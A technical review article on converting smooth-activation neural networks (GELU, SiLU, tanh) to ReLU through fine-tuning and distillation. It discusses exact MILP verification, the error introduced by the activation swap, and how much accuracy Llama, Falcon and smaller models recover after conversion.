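# Converting trained smooth-activation networks to ReLU by fine-tuning and distillation

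## Why convert a trained network to ReLU

Converting a trained network to ReLU means using a neural network trained with a smooth activation function to produce one whose activation function consists of two straight pieces. One reason to do this is that ReLU outputs many exact zeros, and a computer can skip the arithmetic that involves them. Another is that exact verifiers can handle ReLU networks. Given enough time, these programs either prove that a property holds for every input in some region or return an input that violates it.

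### Layers and activation functions

Each layer of a feed-forward network multiplies the previous layer's output vector v by a weight matrix W and adds a vector of constants b. The result, Wv + b, contains one number for each neuron, called its pre-activation. The layer then applies its activation function to each pre-activation separately. Without activation functions, the whole network would compute an affine function (one matrix multiplication plus a constant), however many layers it had.

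ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the function max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The original transformer, the architecture behind current language models, used it. Later models moved to smoother curves, which had a reputation for slightly faster training and better final accuracy. *ReLU Strikes Back* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2023) lists SiLU as the activation function in PaLM and Llama, and GELU as the one in MPT and Falcon. SiLU multiplies x by the sigmoid σ(x) = eˣ/(eˣ + 1), which rises from 0 to 1. GELU multiplies x by Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Another smooth activation function, the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1.

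| Function | Formula | x = −3 | x = −1 | x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, x) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| SiLU | x·σ(x) | −0.142 | −0.269 | 0.731 |
| GELU | x·Φ(x) | −0.004 | −0.159 | 0.841 |
| Steeper SiLU | x·σ(8x) | about −10⁻¹⁰ | −0.0003 | 0.9997 |
| tanh | (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/(eˣ + e⁻ˣ) | −0.995 | −0.762 | 0.762 |

All the rows except tanh belong, exactly or nearly, to the family x·σ(βx). Setting β = 1 gives SiLU, and β = 1.7 gives a close approximation of GELU. As β grows, σ(βx) approaches a step from 0 to 1, so the function approaches ReLU. SiLU and GELU are therefore close to ReLU, whereas tanh levels off at 1 for large positive inputs, where ReLU keeps growing. The smooth functions in the family approach zero for large negative inputs but do not reach it, so their outputs still have to go through the next multiplication.

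### Fine-tuning and distillation

Fine-tuning continues training a network from its existing weights, usually in small steps and on much less data than the original training. To convert a network, an engineer first replaces its activation function with ReLU in the code. The weights stay the same, but the network now computes something different, so the extra training adjusts the weights to the new function. Mirzadeh and colleagues, who named this process relufication, applied it to Llama and Falcon models with 7 billion parameters. They used the original training recipes except for a fixed, low learning rate, and trained on 30 to 50 billion tokens of web text, which they estimated to be 3 to 5 percent of Llama's original training.

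Distillation instead trains a new network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of the trained network, the teacher, on a large set of inputs. For a classifier, these outputs are typically the full list of class scores, which carry more information than the correct label alone. The student need not share the teacher's architecture, so it can use ReLU from the beginning and can be much smaller. However, it does not start from the teacher's weights, and nothing ensures that it matches the teacher on inputs unlike those in the training set.

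### What an exact verifier decides

For example, the input region for an image classifier might be all images that differ from one correctly labeled photograph by at most ε in every pixel, and the property might be that the correct class scores highest throughout that region. A verifier has to cover the whole region, which testing can only sample.

Verification tools take such a question as a description of a counterexample, commonly written in a language called VNN-LIB. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the current version, in which a query contains a version number, declarations of the network's inputs and outputs, and a list of assertions about them. For the photograph, the assertions confine each pixel to its interval and require some wrong class to score at least as high as the right one. If an input satisfies all the assertions, the verifier returns it;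 otherwise, the property holds. At the field's annual competition, a correct answer of either kind earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

Incomplete verifiers save time by reasoning about a set somewhat larger than the outputs the network can produce, and for some inputs they give no answer. An exact verifier works with the true set. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) applied an exact verifier to a classifier of handwritten digits. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, their program found a misclassified perturbation for 4.38 percent of the test images and proved the classifier robust on the rest.

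### Encoding one ReLU

Their method translates the network into a mixed-integer linear program, a list of linear inequalities in which some variables may take only whole-number values. The affine part of each layer is linear already. The ReLU needs a small device. Let z be a neuron's pre-activation and y its output, and suppose the verifier has worked out bounds l and u, with l negative and u positive, such that z stays between them over the whole input region. It then introduces one binary variable a, which is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off, and writes:

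```
y ≥ 0
y ≥ z
y ≤ u·a
y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)
a = 0 or a = 1
```

For example, suppose a neuron has two inputs and z = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.5, and the input region is every point within 0.1 of (0.5, 0.4) in each coordinate. The smallest possible z is 2(0.4) − 3(0.5) + 0.5 = −0.2 and the largest is 2(0.6) − 3(0.3) + 0.5 = 0.8, so l = −0.2 and u = 0.8. When a = 1, the last inequality becomes y ≤ z. Together with y ≥ z, this forces y = z, and y ≥ 0 then allows only non-negative z. When a = 0, the third inequality becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0, and y ≥ z allows only z ≤ 0. Together, the two settings reproduce max(0, z) exactly. If the region were half as wide, the bounds would be 0.05 and 0.55. The neuron would then be on throughout the region (a stable neuron), and the verifier could write y = z and drop the binary variable.

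The binary variable also makes the problem hard to solve. If the solver lets a take any value between 0 and 1, the problem becomes an ordinary linear program, which is easy, but the constraints then allow outputs that the neuron cannot produce. At z = 0.3, for example, they allow y up to 0.4. For a neuron with several inputs, the constraints can be looser than necessary. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) gives the example of z = x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 with both inputs between 0 and 1. At the corner (1, 0) the neuron outputs 0, but the relaxed constraints allow 0.25, which the further linear inequality y ≤ 0.5x₂ would exclude. Such inequalities help, but to get an exact answer the solver must generally split the problem into cases, treating a = 0 and a = 1 separately.

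Each ReLU has two straight pieces, so a network with n ReLUs can have 2ⁿ combinations of pieces. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) stated in *Reluplex* that the verification problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that a solution is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in the proof and repaired them. To show that solutions are quick to check, they guess which straight piece applies at each neuron, which leaves a linear program. Verifiers work in a similar way. This argument covers every piecewise linear activation. The problem is still NP-complete even for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and one output.

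These are worst-case results, but Katz and colleagues proved several properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, where trying all 2³⁰⁰ combinations would be infeasible. Sälzer and Lange also show that the problem is solvable in polynomial time if the number of piecewise linear neurons stays below a fixed limit. In the worst case, the number of undecided neurons matters much more than the number of weights.

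### Why a curve has no exact encoding

A mixed-integer linear encoding cannot represent GELU, SiLU or tanh exactly, however many variables it uses. Once its binary variables are fixed, only linear inequalities remain, and their solutions form a polyhedron, a shape with flat sides. With b binary variables there are at most 2ᵇ combinations of values, so the encoding describes a finite union of polyhedra. The graph of ReLU is such a union because it consists of two straight lines joined at zero. The graph of GELU contains no straight segments. A polyhedron contains the segment between any two of its points, so any polyhedron inside the GELU graph can hold only one point, and finitely many points cannot make up a curve. Allowing integer variables with values other than 0 and 1 does not help on a bounded region. The general theorem is due to Jeroslow and Lowe, and *Mixed-integer bilevel representability*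 (2018) extends it to sets with open boundaries.

Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022) note in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* that functions with an exact mixed-integer encoding can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region to any desired accuracy. One could therefore approximate GELU with many short segments. But more segments give the solver more cases to check, and the proof would hold only for the segmented approximation unless the verifier also accounted for the error at every neuron.

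Dropping the restriction to linear arithmetic leads to an open problem in logic. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) examines whether an algorithm could always settle verification queries about networks with sigmoid and tanh, among other activations. It shows that this is equivalent to a still unanswered question Tarski posed in the 1950s about the real numbers with the exponential function. *Verisig* (2018) proves that such an algorithm exists for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer, under mild assumptions on the weights, and for deeper ones if every constraint may be off by a small tolerance.

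Smooth networks can still be verified in practice. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2026 competition, bounds curved activations between straight lines and can also split the problem into cases on them. Four of the benchmarks in the overview by Ladner and colleagues include sigmoids, though ReLU is still the usual activation in those benchmarks. Converting to ReLU would add a wider choice of tools and a guarantee that the search ends with an answer, given enough time.

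### The case for conversion

Most large-scale conversion work has instead aimed to make inference more efficient. When a neuron outputs zero, the weights that would carry its output into the next layer contribute nothing, so the computer doesn't need to load them or multiply by them. In OPT, a family of language models trained with ReLU from the start, Mirzadeh and colleagues measured more than 90 percent zeros in every feed-forward layer. For the version with 6.7 billion parameters, skipping the unneeded weights cut the computation per token from 6.6 to 4.5 billion operations. Savings of that size justify converting Llama or Falcon even if nobody plans to verify them. The networks that verifiers work on are far smaller; the largest in the competition's overview has 138 million parameters.

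It is tempting to suppose that the same conversion delivers verifiability as a by-product. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. Performance returns after conversion.
2. The converted network is piecewise linear.
3. Exact verifiers can therefore handle it.
4. Its many zeros leave few case splits, so the verifier finishes in reasonable time.

Each of these steps could fail without the others. Average accuracy on a benchmark can recover while the answers to particular inputs change. Replacing a transformer's activation function doesn't change the operations that normalize computed quantities or multiply them by one another. A verifier may accept a network as input and then run out of time on it. Most of the practical benefit would come from the step from zeros to case splits, since *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng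 and colleagues, 2018) identifies branching on ReLUs as the main bottleneck of exact verification. That step is also the least certain, because the proportion of zeros in OPT is an average over ordinary text, whereas a verifier can drop a case only if the neuron stays on or stays off over the entire input region.

A proof about the converted network does not cover the original, even if the two agree on every test input. Extending it to the original would require a bound on how far the two can differ anywhere in the region. Schwan and colleagues compute such a bound for a ReLU controller and the slower control policy it approximates, but their method requires both to have an exact mixed-integer encoding, which a smooth teacher lacks. The converted network must therefore be the one deployed, and its users bear any loss of accuracy from conversion. VNN-LIB supports this because a query declares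 only the network's inputs and outputs, and the user supplies the model file separately, which can be the same file that runs in deployment. However, the proof still treats the network as a function on real numbers, and Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks whose behaviour changes with the rounding and order of operations on the machine that runs them.

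## What swapping the activation does to a network, and how fine-tuning repairs it

Replacing GELU or SiLU with ReLU raises a neuron's output by a small amount that depends only on the absolute value of its pre-activation. Adjusting the next layer's biases can cancel part of this change, and fine-tuning has to correct the rest.

### The error at a single neuron

For positive x, ReLU outputs x and GELU outputs xΦ(x), so the two functions differ by x(1 − Φ(x)). Because the normal distribution is symmetric, 1 − Φ(x) equals Φ(−x), so the difference is xΦ(−x). For negative x, ReLU outputs 0 and the difference is −xΦ(x). One formula covers both cases:

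```
ReLU(x) − GELU(x) = |x|·Φ(−|x|)
```

Replacing GELU with ReLU changes a unit's output by ReLU(x) − GELU(x) = |x|Φ(−|x|), where x is the unit's input and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This error is never negative. It is zero at x = 0, peaks at 0.170 when |x| is about 0.75, and falls to 0.046 at |x| = 2 and 0.004 at |x| = 3. For SiLU, the sigmoid σ replaces Φ, which makes the error larger and slower to shrink. It peaks at 0.278 when |x| is about 1.28 and is still 0.142 at |x| = 3. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a scaled version of the GELU formula to prove that a GELU network can closely approximate a certain ReLU network.

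For the wider family x·σ(βx), the error is |x|·σ(−β|x|). This is SiLU's error at βx, divided by β, so its peak is about 0.278/β, or 0.035 when β = 8.

The error never exceeds a fixed maximum, so how much it matters depends on the scale of the pre-activations. An error of 0.17 is serious in a layer where pre-activations are typically around 1, but negligible where they are around 50.

### What reaches the next layer

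Suppose two neurons have pre-activations −0.75 and 2.0. They output −0.170 and 1.954 with GELU, and 0 and 2 with ReLU. A neuron in the next layer that gives them weights 1 and −0.5 receives −1.147 before the swap and −1.000 after it, a rise of 0.147. If another input produces pre-activations of −2.0 and 0.75, the same neuron receives −0.336 before the swap and −0.375 after it, a fall of 0.039.

Over these two inputs, the next neuron's pre-activation rises by 0.054 on average. Lowering its bias (the constant it adds) by 0.054 removes that average and leaves errors of +0.093 and −0.093. The same correction works for a whole layer. If e is the vector of errors in the layer's outputs and W is the next layer's weight matrix, the next layer's pre-activations change by We. Replacing the next layer's bias b with b − Wμ, where μ is the average of e over the data, reduces the change to W(e − μ). Fine-tuning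 then only has to correct the variation around the average.

How much this helps depends on how the error varies. If a neuron's pre-activations follow a standard normal distribution, the GELU error has an average of 0.117 and a standard deviation of 0.049, so subtracting the average removes about 85 percent of the mean squared error. The average is large because the error always has the same sign. The correction helped less in the example above because the two weights have opposite signs, so the average errors partly cancel even without it.

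An engineer can estimate μ by running the original network on some data, without any training. If a layer has no bias to adjust, a batch normalization layer can make the same correction. It subtracts the average of each quantity over the data, so recomputing its stored averages removes the average error.

Fine-tuning reduces the remaining error by gradient descent, but an input that leaves a ReLU neuron off provides no gradient for that neuron's incoming or outgoing weights. A small change to the incoming weights leaves the neuron's output at zero, and the outgoing weights multiply that zero. The correction for that input has to come from the neurons that are on, the biases of later layers, and earlier layers that reach the output by other routes. GELU and SiLU have a nonzero slope almost everywhere below zero, so training with them first lets nearly every input adjust every neuron's weights.

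### Why tanh and the sigmoid need a different replacement

Tanh levels off at 1, so a direct swap to ReLU produces an error without a ceiling. At x = 2 it is already 1.04, and from there it grows almost as fast as x. A better replacement is tanh's clipped version, which equals x between −1 and 1 and stays constant outside that range. Two ReLUs can express it exactly:

```
clip(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1
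```

The largest gap between this function and tanh is 0.238, at |x| = 1. For the sigmoid, the corresponding function rises in a straight line from 0 at x = −2 to 1 at x = 2, and the largest gap is 0.119.

This approach has two drawbacks. Each clipped neuron has two corners, so an exact verifier may need two binary variables for it instead of one. The error also changes sign with x, so it averages to zero over a symmetric distribution of pre-activations, and adjusting the biases doesn't help. An engineer who wants a single plain ReLU per neuron should expect much more retraining, because the network has to adapt to having no upper limit. The conversion experiments below all start from GELU or SiLU networks.

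### Conversion with one epoch of fine-tuning

Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues (2026), in *Bug or Feature²*, trained three networks with GELU, replaced it with ReLU, and fine-tuned each network for one epoch, a single pass through the training data. Two of the networks classified the small photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes. One was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain stack of fully connected layers, and the other was ResNet-18, a convolutional network with batch normalization. The third network, MaxViT-Tiny, which combines convolutions with a vision transformer, classified ImageNet photographs into a thousand classes.

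| Network | Accuracy with GELU | Accuracy after conversion | Zeros after conversion | Accuracy of ReLU from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 51.49% | 51.55% | 70.4% | 46.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 94.03% | 93.05% | 57.8% | 93.8% |
| MaxViT-Tiny | 70.30% | 70.15% | 74.0% | 69.6% |

MaxViT-Tiny converted well. After one epoch beyond the original 60, it had lost 0.15 points and was still ahead of the version trained with ReLU from the start. The MLP result is harder to interpret. The paper's appendix lists five training epochs for its CIFAR-10 MLPs, so a sixth might have improved the network with any activation function, and the table doesn't include a GELU network trained for the same extra epoch.

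ResNet-18 lost about one percentage point of accuracy, so it made a sixth more mistakes. The zero activations probably didn't cause the loss, since a ResNet-18 that Shvetsov and colleagues trained with 69 percent zeros reached 94.3 percent accuracy. One epoch may have been too short. They also converted the network to a ReLU variant that adds noise to negative pre-activations during training, but this did worse, with 92.31 percent accuracy and 55.5 percent zeros.

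### Weight drift

Shvetsov and colleagues attribute the ease of conversion to a change early in the original training that leaves most pre-activations negative by the end (63 percent in the MLP and 70 percent in MaxViT-Tiny). GELU maps many of these to values near zero, so switching to ReLU, which sets them to exactly zero, changes them only slightly.

They trace the negative values to a drift in the weights, and prove that it should occur in a ReLU network with random initial weights. Write the network's output as a sum of terms vⱼ·ReLU(pⱼ), where pⱼ is the pre-activation of neuron j in some layer and the vector vⱼ describes what the later layers do with its output. If the loss is half the squared distance between the output and the target y, its derivative with respect to a positive pre-activation pᵢ is:

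```
Σⱼ ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩·ReLU(pⱼ) − ⟨vᵢ, y⟩
```

The random weights are unrelated to the target, so the last term averages to zero. In the sum, the product of vᵢ with itself is positive, the other products are non-negative on average, and ReLU outputs are never negative. The derivative is therefore positive on average, so gradient descent lowers pᵢ. Intuitively, an untrained neuron adds noise to the output, and reducing that noise reduces the network's error. The neuron's inputs are outputs of an earlier ReLU, which are also non-negative, so gradient descent lowers pᵢ by making the neuron's weights more negative. The argument for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is similar but approximate.

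Experiments support the main prediction. In an MLP trained on random inputs and random targets, weights drifted negative with ReLU and, more weakly, with GELU and SiLU. The first layer's weights did not drift, which fits the argument because that layer's inputs are zero-centered data rather than outputs of an activation function.

However, the drift has several gaps as an explanation of why conversion works. The proof holds only for ReLU networks at initialization, whereas the converted networks were trained with GELU. Two of the three converted networks are also poor examples of the drift. In MaxViT-Tiny, the average weight rose slightly under GELU. In ResNet-18, batch normalization disrupts the drift, and the paper reports 43 percent negative pre-activations in one table and 58 percent in another.

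The error from the swap depends only on |x|, so pre-activations of −0.75 and +0.75 produce the same error. Shifting a standard normal distribution of pre-activations down by 0.5 raises the share of negative values from 50 to 69 percent, but lowers the average GELU error only from 0.117 to 0.114. Negative pre-activations therefore explain why ReLU produces so many zeros, but they help explain why accuracy survives only if they also lie far from zero.

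The measurements don't settle that. Between 1.5 and 8 percent of the GELU outputs had a magnitude below 10⁻⁷, but an output is that small only when the pre-activation is below about −5.5 or almost exactly zero. The share of pre-activations between −2 and −5.5, where swapping GELU for ReLU already causes little error, would be more informative.

Shvetsov and colleagues also infer that conversion barely changes the weights, because the share of negative pre-activations moves by at most seven percentage points. This evidence is indirect, since the weights can change considerably while that share stays the same. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that the whole distribution of pre-activations also kept its shape during fine-tuning in 7-billion-parameter language models. An engineer can therefore estimate the proportion of zeros before conversion by counting the negative pre-activations in the original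 network.

### Abrupt and gradual replacement

All of these conversions replaced the activation function in one step. The alternative is to change it gradually so that the weights can adapt. In *λ-GELU*, Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues (2026) tested this with x·Φ(λx), which is GELU at λ = 1 and approaches ReLU as λ grows. They let each layer learn its own λ for the first quarter of training, then raised λ steadily toward 160 over the rest. At λ = 160, the function differs from ReLU by at most 0.0011. Without further training, they then substituted ReLU in both these networks and ordinary GELU networks.

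| Network and data | GELU, before and after swap | Hardened GELU, before and after swap |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, Adult (census records) | 0.85 → 0.80 | 0.81 → 0.81 |
| MLP, Fashion-MNIST | 0.86 → 0.83 | 0.86 → 0.85 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.95 → 0.92 | 0.95 → 0.95 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.74 → 0.67 | 0.74 → 0.72 |
| DeiT-Tiny, TinyImageNet | 0.71 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.72 |

The middle column shows the accuracy lost in an abrupt swap, 3 to 7 points in these small networks. Gradual hardening avoids most of this loss on the image datasets. On the census records, most of the apparent gain is not real, because hardening had already lowered accuracy by four points before the swap, and the final difference is one point.

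GPT-2 deteriorated severely with and without hardening, and Pérez-Corral and colleagues left it out of their results table. This is surprising, since a change of 0.0011 per neuron should hardly matter. It happened possibly because they applied the swap to the checkpoint with the best validation score, which can come from a point in training when λ was still far below its target. In their GPT-2 runs without hardening, the best score came as early as epoch 7.

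Another way to soften the change is to mix the two functions at random. Lomeli, Douze and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic activations*, trained language models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters from scratch. In some of them, each negative pre-activation went through SiLU with probability p and through ReLU otherwise. The average output for a negative input was therefore p times that of SiLU, and the network also trained regularly with exact zeros. These models used ReLU alone for the last 5 percent of training.

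For the larger model, this produced a validation loss of 1.992 with p = 0.3. The same model reached 1.974 when trained entirely with SiLU and 2.043 when trained entirely with ReLU, so the mixture closed about three quarters of the gap. Both stages were necessary. Without the final ReLU phase, the mixed model had a loss of 2.257 when run with ReLU. When training switched abruptly from pure SiLU to ReLU near the end, the loss spiked and quickly recovered, but the result was no better than training with ReLU from the start.

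A longer final phase didn't help either. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model with p = 0.5, the loss was 2.144 when the last 5 percent of training steps used ReLU and 2.155 when the last 20 percent did.

These results conflict with an experiment by Mirzadeh and colleagues, who trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model from scratch with several members of the x·σ(βx) family and found almost no difference in performance. One difference is that Lomeli and colleagues used gated feed-forward blocks, in which a second projection multiplies the activation function's output, while the OPT architecture used by Mirzadeh and colleagues has no gate. If ReLU does perform worse in gated models, some of the loss after conversion comes from ReLU itself, and no schedule will remove that part.

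Both experiments on gradual replacement changed the activation function during the original training. Someone converting a finished model could raise λ or lower p during fine-tuning, but would have far fewer steps for the transition and often no access to the original data. It is therefore plausible that a gradual swap would help finished models, but the evidence is indirect. For small image classifiers, an abrupt swap followed by one epoch of fine-tuning already lowers accuracy by only a point or less, so a gradual swap could improve little on it.

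### What the fine-tuning should aim for

Fine-tuning minimizes a loss based on either the task or the original network. A task loss measures errors in predicting labels or, in language models, the next token (a word or piece of a word). A loss based on the original network can compare the two networks' outputs using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum of P·log(P/Q) over all possible answers, where P is the original network's probability for an answer and Q is the converted network's. This divergence is zero only when both networks assign the same probabilities. The loss can also compare their hidden states, the vectors inside each network, usually by squared distance.

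Hidden-state matching is well suited to an activation swap because the converted network keeps the original's layers and neurons, so each hidden vector has an obvious counterpart. The bias correction described earlier is the simplest form of this matching. If the weights stay fixed, b − Wμ is the bias that minimizes the squared distance between the old and new pre-activations of the next layer. A fuller version would also adjust W, by ordinary linear regression.

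Direct comparisons of these losses come from compression, where engineers remove weights or layers and then restore the network's performance. *CAST* (2025), which sets many of a language model's weights to zero, adds the KL divergence to the usual next-token loss. With the same training budget, adding it gave significantly better results than the next-token loss alone, especially in smaller models. It also made up for the lack of the original training data, which most developers don't release. *Minitron-SSM* (2025) cites earlier work that ranks the losses the same way, and uses only the KL divergence to restore its pruned models. *Iterative Layer-wise Distillation for Efficient Compression of Large Language Models* (2025) removes whole layers and tests output matching, hidden-state matching and both together.

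An activation swap leaves every weight in place and adds a small error of known sign, whereas pruning deletes parts of the network. There is less to restore after a swap, so the advantage of matching the original could be smaller. Matching would still be the natural choice for someone who wants the converted network to behave like the original on individual inputs, because a task loss doesn't measure that.

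*Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) gives an example of how fine-tuning with a task loss can change a network's outputs. It reports that vision transformers pruned and then fine-tuned on labels were more confident than the original at every level of pruning up to 70 percent. Dividing all the class scores by one fitted constant removed 60 to 81 percent of the KL divergence from the original. This division never changes which class scores highest, so only the remaining 19 to 40 percent could affect whether the correct class scores highest throughout an input region.

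## How much performance language models recover after the swap

Fine-tuning restores most of the performance a language model loses when ReLU replaces its activation function, but usually not all of it. The first large study found a loss of one to two percentage points in average accuracy for two models with 7 billion parameters. A later experiment with a better control found a small loss that extra training hardly reduced. The text used for fine-tuning can change a model much more than the swap does, so a fair measurement must separate the two effects.

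MoEfication, a 2022 method that predates these conversions, divides the neurons of a feed-forward layer into groups so that a model can run only the groups needed for a given input. It relies on activations that are already sparse, with many of them zero, and Mirzadeh and colleagues point out that converting other models to ReLU would allow the method to be used on them too.

### The two-stage procedure

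Each transformer layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token on its own. The feed-forward block multiplies its input by one matrix (the up projection), applies the activation function, and multiplies the result by another matrix (the down projection). Llama's feed-forward block also has a gate.

In stage 1 of relufication, Mirzadeh and colleagues replaced the activation function (in Llama, the one in the gate) with ReLU and fine-tuned each model on 30 billion tokens of RefinedWeb, a filtered collection of web pages. This stage creates zeros only in the input to the down projection. The down projection accounts for about 30 percent of the computation.

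Stage 2 extends the savings to the up and gate projections and to the first matrices of the attention block, which together account for about 55 percent. These matrices all receive a vector from a normalization step, which rescales it to a standard size. Stage 2 inserts a ReLU right after that step to set the vector's negative entries to zero. Fine-tuning for stage 2 used 50 billion tokens.

Stage 2 is a more drastic change than stage 1. A neuron with a pre-activation of −3 changes its output by at most 0.142 in stage 1, whereas stage 2 sets an entry of −3 to 0 where it previously passed through unchanged. Someone converting a model for an exact verifier has no reason to apply stage 2, because it removes no smooth functions and adds more ReLUs that may need case splits.

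### What Falcon and Llama lost

Mirzadeh and colleagues gave the models no worked examples and tested them on nine tasks, including science questions, trivia and sentence completion. The table shows the average and the two tasks on which Falcon lost most. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage, and in BoolQ, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text.

| Model | Zeros entering the down projection | Operations per token | Average accuracy | LAMBADA | BoolQ |
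|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B, original | 1% | 6.6 billion | 66.8% | 74.5% | 73.5% |
| Falcon 7B, stage 1 | 94% | 4.1 billion | 65.2% | 69.2% | 70.6% |
| Falcon 7B, stage 2 | 95% | 2.2 billion | 64.8% | 67.6% | 68.4% |
| Llama 7B, original | 0% | 6.6 billion | 68.4% | 73.1% | 74.8% |
| Llama 7B, stage 1 | 62% | 4.8 billion | 67.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% |
| Llama 7B, stage 2 | 65% | 2.9 billion | 66.4% | 70.7% | 69.9% |

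Falcon's average score fell 1.6 points in stage 1, and Llama's fell 1.3. Mirzadeh and colleagues call the performance within each group comparable, which is fair for the averages but less so for individual tasks. LAMBADA and BoolQ account for just over half of Falcon's stage 1 loss, while its scores on trivia and on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, hardly changed.

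The full results probably list the wrong score for the original Llama on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion task. The listed score is 69.9 percent, almost 15 points above the 55.2 percent after stage 1. With that score, the original model's nine scores average 69.9 percent, but the stated average is 68.4. A HellaSwag score of about 56.3 would produce the stated average, and every other row agrees with its average to within about 0.1. If 69.9 is correct, Llama's average loss in stage 1 is 2.8 points instead of 1.3.

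The number of zero activations doesn't explain the losses in accuracy. Falcon ended with far more zeros than Llama but lost only slightly more accuracy. In much smaller networks, Shvetsov and colleagues found that performance fell sharply once they forced more than about 70 percent of activations to zero, but Falcon had no such drop at 94 percent.

### The missing control

The converted models differ from the originals in both their activation function and their additional training on 30 billion tokens, so a difference in performance could come from either change. Isolating the effect of the swap requires a third model that keeps its smooth activation and goes through the same fine-tuning.

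Mirzadeh and colleagues did train such controls, but left them out of the nine-task comparison. The controls appear in a chart, where all the activation functions reach similar accuracy, and in results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Falcon scored 27.7 percent on MMLU after fine-tuning with GELU and 27.9 percent with ReLU. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25 percent, and Falcon's score had little room to fall. Llama's results are more informative, at about 35 percent with SiLU, GELU and ReLU alike, although that is still only about ten points above chance.

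The OPT models allow a rough estimate of how much of the loss came from fine-tuning and how much from the swap. They had ReLU from the start, so they needed only stage 2, and the version with 6.7 billion parameters lost 1.2 points. That loss combines the effect of the added ReLUs with any effect of fine-tuning. Llama lost 0.7 points between stage 1 and stage 2. Subtracting this from OPT's loss leaves about 0.5 points for fine-tuning, which puts Llama's loss from the swap at about 0.8. For Falcon, the same method gives 0.8 for each. These estimates assume that the losses are additive and that the web text affected all three models equally, which is doubtful because their original training data differed.

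Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning may explain part of the gap, and expect more fine-tuning to close the rest. Later papers mostly accept that the swap loses little performance. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) calls the loss minimal, and reports that further pretraining also restored most of the performance of models converted to dReLU, a variant with a second ReLU in the gated block. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) credits SiLU with "minor but consistent benefits" over ReLU, but cites evidence that targeted training can make up the difference.

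### A comparison with matched training

Lomeli, Groudiev and colleagues (2026), in *Model casting & Low-parameter gating*, included the missing control. They trained a 0.81-billion-parameter SiLU model, with a design based on Llama 3, on roughly 84 billion tokens. They then continued training from that checkpoint with different activation functions, using the same data, learning-rate schedule and budget of about 105 billion tokens each time.

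Besides ReLU, they tried a hybrid called R-S+, which outputs zero for negative inputs and equals SiLU for positive ones. They measured the loss on held-out text, which is the average negative log probability the model assigns to the correct next token.

| Activation after the checkpoint | Loss | Difference from SiLU | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU | 2.145 | | |
| R-S+ | 2.153 | +0.008 | 69% |
| ReLU | 2.159 | +0.014 | 76% |

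A loss difference of 0.014 is small, lowering the typical probability of the correct token from 11.7 to 11.5 percent. But it is unlikely to be due to chance, because the standard deviation of the loss was only 0.002 across comparable SiLU models trained from different random starting points. A model with 70 million parameters showed a similar difference of 0.017.

One appendix table gives 2.153 for the larger SiLU model, which would cut ReLU's disadvantage to 0.006. But all four of the table's SiLU values for that model are identical to the R-S+ values, which suggests a copying error.

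The SiLU model reached a loss of 2.161 in a run with about 42 billion fewer tokens, so switching to ReLU set the model back by about 42 billion of its 190 billion training tokens. This estimate is rough because the SiLU loss did not fall smoothly as the token budget grew.

The comparison with R-S+ shows that setting the negative outputs to zero raised the loss by 0.008, and straightening the positive side added another 0.006. Both sides contribute to the loss, which fits the symmetry of the swap error described earlier.

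Efficiency and verification call for different conversions. R-S+ produces nearly as many zeros as ReLU and loses less performance, so an engineer who only wants faster inference has good reason to keep the curve for positive inputs. R-S+ does not help with exact verification, however, because it is not piecewise linear. Most of the recent results below use R-S+, so they understate the performance lost in a full conversion to ReLU.

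### Whether more training closes the gap

When Lomeli and colleagues repeated the R-S+ experiment with budgets from about 21 to 105 billion tokens, further fine-tuning narrowed the gap between the converted model and its SiLU control but did not close it, as Mirzadeh and colleagues had expected it would. The difference was 0.012 with the smallest budget, 0.009 with 42 billion tokens and 0.008 with the largest. The change between the last two is within the noise.

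ReLU probably behaves the same way. Its loss stayed 0.004 to 0.006 above that of R-S+ at every budget, and the difference showed no sign of narrowing, so part of the gap seems to come from ReLU itself. Longer training improves the converted model, but it improves the SiLU model almost as much.

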